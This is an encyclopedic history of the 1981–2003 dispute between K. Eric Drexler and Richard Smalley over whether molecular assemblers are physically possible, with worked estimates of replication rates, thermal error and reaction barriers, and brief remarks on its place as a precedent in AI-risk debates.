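# The Drexler–Smalley dispute over molecular nanotechnology as a precedent for AI risk

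## What Drexler proposed, 1981–1992

Between 2001 and 2003, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in print over whether molecular assemblers are physically possible. These machines would build structures by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen positions. Smalley held that nobody would ever make one, and most chemists agreed with him. People who argue about the risks of AI cite the dispute because some of Drexler's associates went on to shape early warnings about AI. Critics of those warnings see it as a case of specialists rightly dismissing a speculative danger, while defenders think the specialists dismissed an argument they had not answered.

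Drexler made his case well before the dispute, in a four-page paper in 1981, a popular book in 1986 and a technical book in 1992.

### Feynman's talk and the 1981 paper

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at Caltech titled "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He imagined an operator using quarter-scale mechanical hands to build and control a smaller set, and so on, until perhaps a billion tiny factories ran side by side. He also thought people might one day arrange atoms one by one, so long as the arrangement was chemically stable. Hardly any scientists cited the talk over the next twenty years.

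Drexler started from Richard Feynman's 1959 talk on miniaturization but proposed building upwards from molecules. He made the case in *Molecular engineering*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, when he was at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory. Chipmakers, he observed, start with large pieces of matter and handle atoms in bulk, so as their parts shrink, the graininess of matter shows up as defects. Living cells instead build from small molecules. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into a chain, which folds into a protein with a definite shape. Proteins with matching surfaces then stick together without outside help. The ribosome itself contains more than 50 different proteins, which assemble correctly in a test tube. Biologists could by then write new genes and put them into bacteria, so Drexler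 reasoned that they could make new proteins to use as machine parts.

Drexler argued that engineers could design new proteins even though nobody in 1981 could use a natural protein's amino acid sequence to predict the shape it would fold into. Evolution keeps any protein that folds reliably enough to do its job, whether or not a chemist could predict its shape, but an engineer can choose only the predictable ones. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences; if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, 10^600 usable designs would remain. This calculation gives no method for finding one, but Drexler thought that carefully placing charged, oily and cross-linking groups would sometimes work, and that successes would accumulate.

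Drexler was right, and early, that chemists could design proteins before they solved the problem of predicting how natural proteins fold. In a 1988 note he cited alpha-4, a small protein that the chemist William DeGrado and his colleagues had designed from first principles. Its folded form was more stable than its unfolded form by 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

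Drexler then compared the components of machines to things that cells already contain. Collagen fibres serve as cables, the structure that spins a bacterium's tail serves as a motor, and a single bond between two atoms serves as a bearing that can carry about a billionth of a newton. He argued that such parts could be combined into a manipulator that holds a molecular tool.

### From random collisions to positional control

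Explaining what that tool would do requires a little chemistry. A chemical bond is an attraction that holds two atoms together, usually because they share electrons. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others at a distance of 0.154 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). A reaction breaks some bonds and forms others. The old bonds generally have to stretch before the new ones can form, so the molecules must first get over an energy barrier, even when the product is more stable than the starting molecules.

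In a flask, heat carries reacting molecules over the energy barrier. The molecules move through the liquid and collide at random, and a small fraction of the collisions have both the right orientation and enough energy to cause a reaction. A gram of a typical compound contains some 10^21 molecules, so a small fraction is enough. Chemists have made very intricate molecules this way, but they have trouble changing only one of many similar sites on a large molecule. To do so, they have to mask the other sites temporarily or exploit slight differences in reactivity.

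Drexler proposed positional control, in which a machine determines where a reaction happens solely by holding the reactants in position. Making or breaking bonds this way is called mechanosynthesis. One step might add a small carbon fragment to a growing block of diamond.

The tip of the tool first binds the fragment, leaving its reactive end pointing outwards. The arm then swings the fragment to the chosen spot on the block. A fragment this reactive bonds to almost anything it touches, so nothing else may come within reach on the way, and the advanced versions work in a vacuum or an inert interior. At the spot, the arm pushes the fragment against the block, which supplies some of the energy that heat would supply in a flask. One billionth of a newton acting through 0.1 nanometres supplies 10^-19 joules, about 24 times the thermal energy *kT* at room temperature (*k* is Boltzmann's constant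 and *T* the absolute temperature). If all of that energy went into lowering the reaction's energy barrier, the reaction would run some thirty billion times faster. The arm then pulls back to release the fragment. If the fragment's new bond to the block is stronger than its bond to the tip, it stays behind and the empty tip returns for another load. If the bond to the tip is stronger, the fragment comes away with the tip. Smalley later aimed his "sticky fingers" objection at this release step.

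Proteins are poorly suited to this work because they need water and moderate temperatures. Drexler therefore planned two generations of machines. The first, made of protein, would build the second out of compact, rigid solids with bonds running in all three dimensions. The second generation could work in a near-vacuum, at high or low temperatures, with molecular fragments too reactive to handle in a flask.

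In a section headed "Firmness of the argument", Drexler wrote that a sceptic would have to hold that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot consist of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. To the objection that evolution would already have made such machines if they were useful, he answered that the same reasoning would rule out the wheel and make bone a better structural material than graphite composite. He argued by analogy and did not claim a proof, much as one accepts that a zirconium clock would run although nobody has built one. The analogies are good support for protein design and protein machines, but thin support for the claim that those machines could build the second generation. For that claim he could cite the successes of organic chemists and the advantage of choosing a reaction site by position, but no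 organism that builds rigid machinery in a vacuum.

In a short passage on uses, the paper also estimated that molecular computers could hold 10^15 active elements in a cubic centimetre. Drexler wrote that molecular devices could repair tissue damaged by freezing, which he took as a reason to think about preserving tissue now. He added that anyone concerned with humanity's long-range future had to reckon with the technology's opportunities and dangers, but he did not say what the dangers were.

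### *Engines of Creation* and the arithmetic of replication

Drexler set out these ideas at length five years later in *Engines of Creation: The Coming Era of Nanotechnology* (1986), a book for general readers. The first chapter, reprinted in Aeon Press' *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), begins with the remark that coal and diamond, or cancer and healthy tissue, differ only in how their atoms are arranged. Drexler called the existing methods of handling atoms in large groups "bulk technology" and the methods he expected to come "molecular technology", or nanotechnology. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very fine machining, but Drexler popularized it and used it to mean the capabilities that assemblers would bring.

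Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, proponents of Drexler's programme, liken his 1986 assembler to an industrial robot on a molecular scale. It holds reactive molecules and controls when and where each reaction happens. Their description appears in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a long survey of machines that copy themselves.

The scheme requires assemblers to build copies of themselves because a single assembler would be too slow to be useful. Suppose it places a million atoms a second, a rate Drexler matched to fast enzymes, whose reactions take about a microsecond each. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so one assembler would need more than a trillion years to build it. Making useful amounts of material would take enormous numbers of assemblers, and only assemblers could make that many.

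Drexler estimated how fast replicators might copy themselves, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. A replicator with its arms, chemical equipment and a simple computer would contain less than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, much as a bacterium does under good conditions. One machine building alone would make 36 copies in ten hours (36,000 seconds). But each copy starts building too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and after 36 doublings reaches 2^36, or more than 68 billion.

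Those 68 billion machines would together weigh a little over a milligram. If the doubling continued, they would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38. Drexler knew this would not happen in his example, because the replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals that would run out long before then.

The danger comes from replicators that can survive and copy themselves outside a container. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that outgrow real ones and crowd them out with inedible leaves, and tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that spread on the wind like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. He reported that people interested in the subject already called this the gray goo problem, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. He concluded that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accident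 with replicating assemblers.

The doubling arithmetic shows only how quickly replicators could multiply with unlimited food and energy. Designing one that could live on leaves and soil, powered by sunlight or ordinary chemical fuel, is a separate engineering problem, and a much harder one than designing one that works in a bottle of purified ingredients. Somebody would also have to build such a machine and release it. Drexler thought it was possible because bacteria already live this way and designers have better materials to choose from than evolution had. He later gave up the free-roaming replicator as a way of making things.

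The chapter opens by naming replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as basic threats to people and to life on Earth, so the book belongs to the history of arguments about AI as well as to the history of chemistry. Drexler argued that evolved creatures are nowhere near the limits of what is physically possible, and that machines improve much faster than people do. He thought a state that owned both kinds of machine could arm itself very quickly and would no longer need its own population for labour. He worried about such deliberate use at least as much as about runaway accidents. In 1986 he advised developing the technology first and carefully, beginning with assemblers of limited ability in sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Years later, in an open letter to Smalley, he maintained that he had argued from the beginning for vigorous research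 by the United States and its allies because of the potential for abuse.

### *Nanosystems* and the problem of heat

*Engines of Creation* had no equations, though a physicist could reasonably expect some. Drexler supplied them in his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and in *Nanosystems* (1992), a textbook of more than 500 pages that grew out of the same work. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky was his thesis adviser.

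The central worry is heat. Atoms at room temperature never keep still, and a molecular arm shakes with them. In 1981 Drexler had simply asserted that thermal vibration is a modest fraction of the distance between atoms. The calculation is short. Treat the arm as a spring with stiffness *k_s*, the force in newtons needed to push its tip aside, per metre of displacement. Heat gives such a spring an average energy of ½*kT* in each direction, and a spring displaced by *x* stores ½*k_s x*². Setting the two equal gives the typical distance by which the tip strays from its target:

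σ = √(*kT* / *k_s*)

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, *kT* is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. The table shows the formula's results for three arms. It also shows the chance that the tip is off target by at least one carbon–carbon bond length along one direction at a given moment, assuming the displacements follow a bell curve.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical error σ (nm) | σ as a share of the 0.154 nm bond | Chance of straying a full bond length |
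|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 13% | about 4 in 10^14 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 42% | about 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 130% | about 45% |

With a stiffness of 10 N/m, the tip practically always points at the right atom. At 0.1 N/m, it is off by more than a bond length nearly half the time, and the method fails. Cooling helps little, because σ falls only with the square root of temperature. Even cooling to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen only halves it. Quantum mechanics adds uncertainty too, but according to the encyclopedia AccessScience, thermal vibration is overwhelmingly more important for parts of this kind at room temperature.

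So the arm has to be stiff, which is why diamond appears so often in this literature. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that no other material is as stiff, because carbon atoms are light and bond to one another very strongly. Stiffness also depends on shape: for a solid rod held at one end, sideways stiffness grows with the fourth power of its thickness and falls with the cube of its length. A diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 20 thick has a stiffness of about 25 N/m, while one of the same length but 10 nanometres thick has a stiffness of about 1.5 N/m. The thicker rod contains about five million atoms. The arm Drexler designed in *Nanosystems* is about the same size, 100 nanometres long with roughly four million atoms.

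According to Freitas and Merkle, he calculated that this arm would misplace one part in 10^15 operations. That is ten thousand times fewer errors than the one in 10^11 that the 1981 paper had cited for DNA copying in some cells. A 1999 review of the book on the technology site Slashdot reproduced its list of what appeared "both physically possible and practically realizable". The list includes placing reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, performing more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per device per second, making one-kilogram objects in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), and building factories that could double their own capital stock in the same time. Mechanical computers would execute 10^16 instructions per second for each watt.

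At a million operations a second and one error in 10^15 operations, a single arm would make a mistake about once in thirty years. Placing a kilogram of carbon atoms in an hour, at one atom per operation, would take more than 10^16 such arms, which would weigh only about a gram in total. Together they would make over ten million mistakes a second, and the finished kilogram would contain tens of billions of misplaced atoms. Drexler proposed the usual engineering remedies of spare parts and units that stop when they fail, and *Nanosystems* has whole sections on redundancy and system lifetimes.

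The book also described different machinery, a fixed, desktop-scale plant of the kind later writers call a nanofactory. According to Freitas and Merkle, it takes in small organic molecules and makes about a kilogram of product in about an hour. Sorting devices pick out the right molecules, "mills" of belts and rollers press them together repeatedly, and programmable arms do the more varied work. Larger machines then join the small blocks into bigger ones, in successive stages. Drexler reckoned that if each stage joined a thousand pieces, ten stages would be enough to get from molecules to a car. No machine in the plant moves about freely or feeds on its surroundings. Most readers knew *Engines of Creation*, however, and went on picturing a swarm of machines that did.

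### Calculations without experiments

One part of *Nanosystems* covers physical principles, including the energies of molecules as they deform and react, thermal motion, friction, and damage by light and radiation. It ends with a chapter on mechanosynthesis, which works through several families of reactions that might add carbon to diamond. The next part has designs for bearings, gears, pumps, motors, logic gates and the manufacturing system. An appendix defends this approach as "theoretical applied science", the study of devices that nobody can build yet but that existing physical theory can describe. Drexler tried to show that machines at least this good are physically possible, rather than to make a forecast. He used rough models with wide safety margins so that an error in the details would not invalidate the conclusion. This approach is reasonable for stiffness or heat flow, where the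 models are old and well tested. It is less reliable for chemical reactions, because a margin protects only against errors the designer has thought of, and a reactive fragment may have some easier reaction available that the designer left out.

By 1992 nobody had carried out the cycle of binding, positioning, reacting and releasing that the books' designs depend on, or built any of the arms, bearings or mills. The closest anyone had come was in 1990, when the IBM physicists Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer arranged 35 xenon atoms on a metal surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that images and moves atoms with a very sharp tip. They controlled single atoms, but they worked a few degrees above absolute zero, and xenon clings to a surface so weakly that moving it involved none of the strong bonds that hold a diamond together.

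Drexler's proposal was sketchiest on how to get from the laboratory of 1992 to the factory. He reasoned backwards from the diamond machinery through ever simpler systems until he reached something that chemists of the day might attempt in a liquid, and he estimated development times for the early stages. But he did not explain how to make the tools that would build the first stiff machine. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list his allies compiled in the 2000s, credits *Nanosystems* with the basic scientific case and begins by admitting that a great many technical challenges stand in the way of demonstrating feasibility.

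## The dispute with Smalley, 2001–2003

Richard Smalley taught chemistry and physics at Rice University and shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the fullerenes, hollow molecules of pure carbon. He read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later said that it had started his own work at the nanoscale. By 2000 he was the most prominent scientist arguing for the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US government's new nanoscale research programme.

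Smalley rejected molecular assemblers in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a short article in *Scientific American*'s September 2001 special issue on nanotechnology. He wrote that people would "never" see the tiny robots Drexler had in mind.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley began by explaining why assemblers would have to copy themselves. He imagined a machine that placed up to a billion atoms a second. Working alone, it would need millions of years (about 19 million at the full rate) to make one mole of material, which is about 6 × 10^23 atoms, or 12 grams in the case of carbon. He then supposed that the machine contained a billion atoms and could copy itself in one second. After a minute of doubling there would be 2^60 machines, about 10^18, and together they could make a mole in half a millisecond.

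In the 1986 passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, Drexler used an assembly speed a thousand times lower than Smalley's. The table shows the calculation at both speeds for a machine of a billion atoms.

| | Smalley's figure | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms placed per second | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Time for one machine to make a mole | 19 million years | 19 billion years |
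| Time for one machine to copy itself | 1 second | 1,000 seconds |
| Time for 60 doublings | 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| Time for the resulting 10^18 machines to make a mole | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |

The slower speed makes replication less startling but even more necessary. It has no bearing on Smalley's main argument, which was about chemistry.

How firmly an atom sticks depends on the position and identity of all the atoms close by, because the electrons that hold atoms together are shared across several bonds. A machine inserting one new atom therefore has to control the neighbours too. Smalley put their number at five to fifteen, in a region about a nanometre on each side, and supposed that the machine would need a separate manipulator for each of them. Manipulators are made of atoms, so they have a minimum size, and that many will not fit around so small a space. He called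 this the fat fingers problem. The sticky fingers problem was that the manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom it was carrying, so that it would often be impossible to release that atom in the right place. Smalley concluded that both problems were fundamental and unavoidable.

Both arguments have a gap. The neighbouring atoms matter, but it does not follow that something has to grip each one. Chemists get the products they want in an ordinary flask without gripping any atoms, because most of the atoms stay bonded to their own molecules and move only as far as those bonds allow. The sticky fingers problem is real, but Smalley claimed only that release would "often" fail. To show that assemblers are impossible, he would have needed to show that release fails for every set of reactions that could build something useful.

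Hal Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted long excerpts to a mailing list and remarked that they held little new for anyone who knew Smalley's earlier criticisms. Smalley had made both objections in 1997, in his keynote talk at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded to prepare society for new technologies. Pescovitz interviewed him afterwards for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Smalley said that some 10 or 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and each can move in three directions, so the machine has up to 60 separate motions to control. He said a bare finger could not do this, but with a catalyst or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) on the end of the finger, "then I think you can do it".

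In 1997 Smalley's position was much milder than "never". He thought the problem was the tip of the tool and that a good enough tip might solve it. Even in autumn 2001 he told Preuss, in *Nanosecrets of Everyday Things*, that molecular assemblers had existed for a long time: "We call them catalysts."

The subject became frightening between 1997 and 2001. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* warning that self-replicating machines might destroy humanity. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* excerpts Smalley's reply, which he wrote for an official report on the social implications of nanotechnology. He called such machines "an impossible, childish fantasy" and urged that fear of them should not drive the country away from the field or hold up the NNI. His wish to protect the field helps to explain why he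 attacked the free-roaming robot of 1986 and paid little attention to the fixed machinery that Drexler described in 1992, though it does not make his chemistry wrong.

### The rebuttal of 2001

Drexler and seven colleagues, among them Freitas, Merkle and Peterson, published a reply through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing by mid-December 2001. They objected first to the speed Smalley had assumed. *Nanosystems* had proposed a million operations a second, and they calculated that a diamond-like machine working a thousand times faster would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. They thought an error of that size showed a poor grasp of the proposal. The correction was fair, but it did not address Smalley's two chemical objections.

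They answered the "fat fingers" objection by arguing that many reactions involve only two reactants, one of which can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other. Freitas and Merkle developed the point in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, where they noted that Merkle had studied reactions using two, three and even four tools at once, still far fewer than fifteen. They also suggested that chemists could avoid any crowding by making parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk by ordinary methods, so that a machine would only need to join them. This leaves more room for the tool, but several bonds may have to form at once where two parts meet, and Freitas and Merkle did not work through an example.

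Their best argument was the ribosome, which builds proteins without running into Smalley's "fat fingers" or "sticky fingers" problems. If those problems were fundamental, ribosomes could not exist. The example disproves Smalley's claim as he worded it. It is weaker evidence for Drexler's machines, because the ribosome works in water, makes one kind of bond, and produces a floppy chain that has to fold itself afterwards, none of which suggests how to add carbon to a block of diamond.

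The rebuttal conceded that sticky fingers would make some reactions fail but denied that they would make all of them fail. Merkle and Stephen Walch had already published a worked example, a 1998 calculation of how a tool could place a carbon atom on a diamond surface. The tool ends in a reactive carbon atom, attached by a double bond. It lowers this carbon onto a pair of bonded atoms on the surface, and the carbon inserts itself between them with no energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks the weaker half of the double bond, because that half exists only while the two ends line up. Finally, the tool pulls away, breaking the other half and leaving the carbon on the surface.

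In this case the tip releases its load because the designers chose bonds that a twist and a pull can break in the right order. This answers the "sticky fingers" objection for one reaction, but the result came from quantum-chemical calculation, and nobody had built the tool.

### Four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*

Smalley did not reply in print, and in April 2003 Drexler sent him an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. Smalley promised an answer, and in July Drexler wrote again to remind him, adding that Smalley's words had been very effective in changing how people saw the question. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, then arranged an exchange and made it the cover story of its 1 December 2003 issue. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the two men as advocates of the same field who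 disagreed on the basic question of whether molecular assemblers are physically possible.

Drexler's letter from April came first. He accused Smalley of publicly misrepresenting his work. He wrote that no proposal had ever included what he called "Smalley fingers", and that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither had nor needed them. He said he had always proposed to guide chemical synthesis by positioning reactive molecules, not by handling individual atoms. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review of the idea, and closed with Smalley's own earlier remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

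Drexler was right about the fingers. One description of an assembler arm, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, has a single tool at the tip, not a crowd of manipulators around one atom, and a mechanism replaces spent tools through the hollow arm. Drexler's denial that he had ever proposed handling atoms one at a time was weaker. He had himself measured assemblers by how many atoms they place per second, and popular accounts went further. The one in MIT Technology Review has a robotic arm sweeping back and forth, adding atoms to a surface and removing them. The diagram printed with his letter in *Chemical & Engineering News* shows the carbon tool described above, which leaves behind exactly one atom. Smalley therefore had some excuse for picturing atom-by-atom construction, but he added the many fingers himself.

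Smalley replied warmly, apologising for any offence and praising *Engines of Creation* and the Foresight Institute. He wrote that he was glad they now agreed that a machine with such fingers could never work. He argued that the same reasoning ruled out fingers carrying larger pieces, since a larger piece has more atoms to keep in line. He agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzyme would come from and whether there would be a living cell inside the robot. He also asked how the machine would pick the right enzyme, hold it correctly, and notice when it was damaged. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and that living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If Drexler had a way to do enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley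 asked him to explain it.

Drexler had written that assemblers resemble enzymes in lacking fingers, but Smalley misread this to mean that assemblers would use enzymes as tools. Several of his questions, such as the one about the living cell, therefore concern a machine that nobody had proposed. Still, he had found the weakest part of the programme. Drexler's 1981 plan did begin with protein machines in water. It was reasonable to ask what chemistry would lead from them to the rigid second generation, and Drexler had never answered that in detail.

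Drexler did not answer it in his second letter either. He said that the questions went beyond chemistry to systems engineering, and he described the nanofactory of *Nanosystems*, which contains no enzymes, cells or roaming robots. At the smallest scale it does "machine-phase" chemistry, in which conveyors and positioning devices bring the reactants together without a liquid. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site can provide the effects of a solvent or catalyst. If an arrangement yields the wrong product, the designer chooses different conditions or a different product.

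Most of Drexler's letter was about the finished factory. He covered the route from the laboratory to the factory in one sentence, saying that chemists would use self-assembly, and perhaps scanning probes, to make molecular machines that work in solution, use these to gain some control over position, and use that control to build better machines.

Smalley's last letter had none of the earlier warmth. He wrote that Drexler had walked out of the room where they could talk about real chemistry and gone back to his mechanical world. He argued that pushing two molecules together will usually produce a reaction other than the wanted one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He wrote that a tool needs a large group of atoms shaped around the reactants,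 much like an enzyme, to guide a reaction properly. It would also need a liquid, which for known enzymes is water.

Smalley ended by describing essays that about 700 Houston-area pupils had written before he spoke to them. He had read the best thirty. Nearly half of those thirty writers believed self-replicating robots were possible, and most of them were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he promised that no such monster would ever exist. He did not mention the independent review that Drexler had asked for in both letters.

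The New Atlantis judged at the time that the two had talked past each other and that Smalley had in the end abandoned scientific reasoning for an emotional appeal. The second criticism is fair to the last paragraph of his letter, but his objection about the short list was new and better than anything in his 2001 article.

The letters are confusing partly because they mix three questions: whether positional chemistry works at all, whether it is general enough to build machines, and whether a machine could copy itself. Smalley tended to treat doubt about any one of these as settling the others, and Drexler often answered questions about whether positional chemistry was general enough with examples that showed only that it was possible.

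### Whether positional chemistry works at all

By 2003 there was experimental evidence that a single tip can hold a reactant, place it and let it go. In 1999 the physicists Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface, carry it to an iron atom and bond the two together. They then bonded a second molecule to the same iron atom. Freitas and Merkle cite the experiment against the fat fingers argument. However, the surface was at 13 kelvin, far from factory conditions, and the bond between iron and carbon monoxide is weaker and more easily made than the bonds in diamond.

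In his last letter, Smalley accepted that a robot arm pushing molecules together would get a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of Drexler's side published after the exchange, presents this as a retreat in which Smalley "now concedes the central scientific issue" by accepting that nanomachines can guide reactions without impossible fingers. But the 1997 interview shows that he had accepted this before he wrote the article. In 2003 he instead gave up the claim that his two finger problems could not be avoided, and his last letter does not mention sticky fingers.

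### Whether it is general enough to build machines

This was the real disagreement, and Smalley defended his side of it with one poor argument and one good one.

Smalley's poor argument was that any enzyme-like tool would need a liquid medium, and that for the enzymes we know the liquid has to be water. But in 1984 the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov and Aleksey Zaks had reported in *Science* that a fat-digesting enzyme from the pig pancreas kept working in 99 per cent organic solvent. When they dried it further, it stayed active for many hours at 100 °C. Foresight Institute adds that some enzymes act on vapours, with no liquid at all. Within days of the exchange, Drexler said in a statement that Smalley's understanding of enzymes was 19 years out of date, as The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* reported.

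Smalley, a Nobel laureate, was wrong on this point of fact, and Drexler was right. Drexler could have corrected him in the magazine, since Smalley first made the claim in the letter Drexler was answering, but Drexler wrote only that his factories would contain no enzymes.

Klibanov's results give only limited support to the nanofactory, however. His enzymes had folded in water before he dried them, and most enzymes keep a thin layer of water molecules even in a dry solvent. They often work much more slowly in solvents than in water, and they still catalyse the same kinds of reaction as in a cell. Nobody had used one to make diamond or silicon. Chemical vapour deposition, which Drexler mentioned in passing, was a better counterexample to Smalley's demand for a liquid. In this process, gases react on a hot surface and leave a solid film, and industry already used it to grow silicon and diamond.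 Dry chemistry can therefore make the hard materials that Smalley listed as beyond the reach of biology, though this process does so without controlling where each atom lands.

Smalley's good argument was, in effect, that holding two molecules in place controls only a few of their motions. An arm can fix a reactant's position and orientation, which take six coordinates to describe, but the 20 atoms in his 1997 example have 60. The reaction follows the easiest path through all 60 dimensions, and that path may lead to a product the designer did not want.

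Drexler's reply rested on transition-state theory, the standard account of reaction rates. It gives the rate at which two molecules held together will react roughly as

rate = ν × e^(−*E*/*kT*)

Here ν is the number of attempts per second, about 10^13 for vibrating atoms, *E* is the energy barrier, and *kT* is the thermal energy used earlier for the shaking arm. The chance that the reaction hasn't happened after time *t* is e^(−rate × *t*). If it must finish within a microsecond and may fail once in 10^15 times, the error rate Drexler calculated for his arm's positioning, the rate has to be about 3.5 × 10^7 per second. That requires a barrier no higher than about 12.6 *kT*, which is low for a chemical reaction. But the arm's push can supply up to another 24 *kT*, so many ordinary reactions would be fast enough, which makes Drexler's case on speed strong.

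The wanted reaction must be fast, and the unwanted reactions must be slow. If only one mistake in 10^15 is allowed, the barrier to every competing reaction has to be about 35 *kT* higher than the barrier to the wanted one. That difference is roughly a quarter of the energy it takes to break a carbon–carbon bond.

Some competing reactions happen at the wrong place, such as the next atom along, and a stiff arm is good at preventing these. Bending an arm by one bond length takes about 29 *kT* of energy if its stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, and about 72 *kT* if its stiffness is 25. This is what Drexler meant when he wrote that positional control avoids most side reactions by keeping the reactants away from the wrong partners.

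The other kind of unwanted reaction happens at the right place. The fragment might attach by the wrong atom, pull a hydrogen off the surface instead of bonding to it, rearrange into a more stable shape, or break away with a piece of the tool. Stiffness does not help here, and pushing harder may speed up the wrong reaction as much as the right one. The designer can only look for reactants for which every alternative has an energy barrier at least 35 *kT* higher than the intended reaction's, and must check each case separately. Smalley's remark about the short list applies fully to these reactions, and Drexler's advice to try other conditions or another product does not show how many cases would pass.

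By 2003 researchers had checked only a few cases. Charles Musgrave, Merkle and colleagues had calculated in 1991 how a tool might pull hydrogen atoms off a surface. The carbon tool followed in 1998, and in 2003 Merkle and Freitas analysed one that places carbon atoms in pairs. All of these calculations concerned carbon and hydrogen, and most concerned diamond. The list was short, as Smalley suspected, but this was partly because few people had tried to add to it.

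A short list of usable reactions might not have ruled out Drexler's proposal. The ribosome makes the proteins of all living things by repeating one bond-forming reaction with about twenty building blocks. A machine that could only remove hydrogen from a diamond surface and add carbon might still make many shapes, including gears and bearings. But Drexler had claimed much more. He told Smalley that nanofactories would make products containing "chemically diverse structures", and a laptop computer, one of the products his supporters had in mind, needs metals and semiconductors as well as stiff carbon. In 2003 Smalley could not rule out gears made this way, but Drexler could not show that the available reactions were enough to make a computer.

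Drexler also told Smalley that the supporting analysis in *Nanosystems* "has withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". It had received some scrutiny, but much less than that implies. His thesis had satisfied examiners at MIT, and journals had accepted several related papers, many of them by the same small circle. Nobody had published a refutation of the book's calculations, and Foresight Institute argues that any serious error would have become well known by then. That argument depends on many qualified people having looked for errors, but Foresight Institute also complains that the sceptics typically ignore the research literature. If they did, their failure to find errors in it tells us little. Drexler himself, at the end of the same letter, called an independent scientific review of the idea "long-overdue". Nobody could have checked the central machine in detail, because *Nanosystems*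 gives the arm a size and a stiffness but does not specify which atom goes where.

Smalley wrote that by failing to provide a strategy, Drexler implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. That does not follow. As Freitas and Merkle point out, one working design proves that something is possible, but proving it impossible means ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. They compare this with computer science, where mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Smalley had no such proof, but in 2003 there was also no good evidence that the dry assembler would work.

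### Whether a machine could copy itself

Freitas and Merkle also point out that fat fingers and sticky fingers are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to replication. No machine can copy itself by mechanosynthesis if mechanosynthesis cannot build machines, but if it can, replication becomes a further engineering problem, and Smalley gave no separate reason to think that problem could not be solved. Bacteria copy themselves, so he could not plausibly have argued that self-copying is impossible in principle.

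Freitas and Merkle add some artificial examples. In Japan, Fujitsu Fanuc ran a factory in which robots made a thousand smaller robots a year with little human help, and in 2002 a team built a small LEGO machine that could assemble a copy of itself. Both started with finished parts, which is easier than making parts from simple chemicals, as a molecular replicator would have to do. Freitas and Merkle nevertheless based a forecast on such cases. The first hand-worked replicator dated from 1957, 45 years before the LEGO machine. The first hand-assembled microscopic replicator was an amoeba that researchers put together from the parts of others in the early 1970s. Adding 45 years to that date gave them a first molecular assembler or nanofactory between 2015 and 2019. None appeared in those years, which is not surprising because the forecast drew a general rule from a single interval.

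The greatest confusion in the letters is over what kind of copying is at stake. Drexler said in his reply to Smalley that his nanofactory can make more nanofactories. It copies itself in that sense, but it sits on a desk, runs under outside control and depends on a supply of prepared chemicals. The machines that worried the Houston schoolchildren roam freely and feed on whatever they find. Drexler had stopped proposing these by 1992. In a later note to the *Journal of Nanobiotechnology*, he said that the gray goo stories grew out of statements in his first book that were obsolete within a few years. Smalley's closing promise about the "self-replicating mechanical nanobot of your dreams" came eleven years after Drexler had described a different machine.

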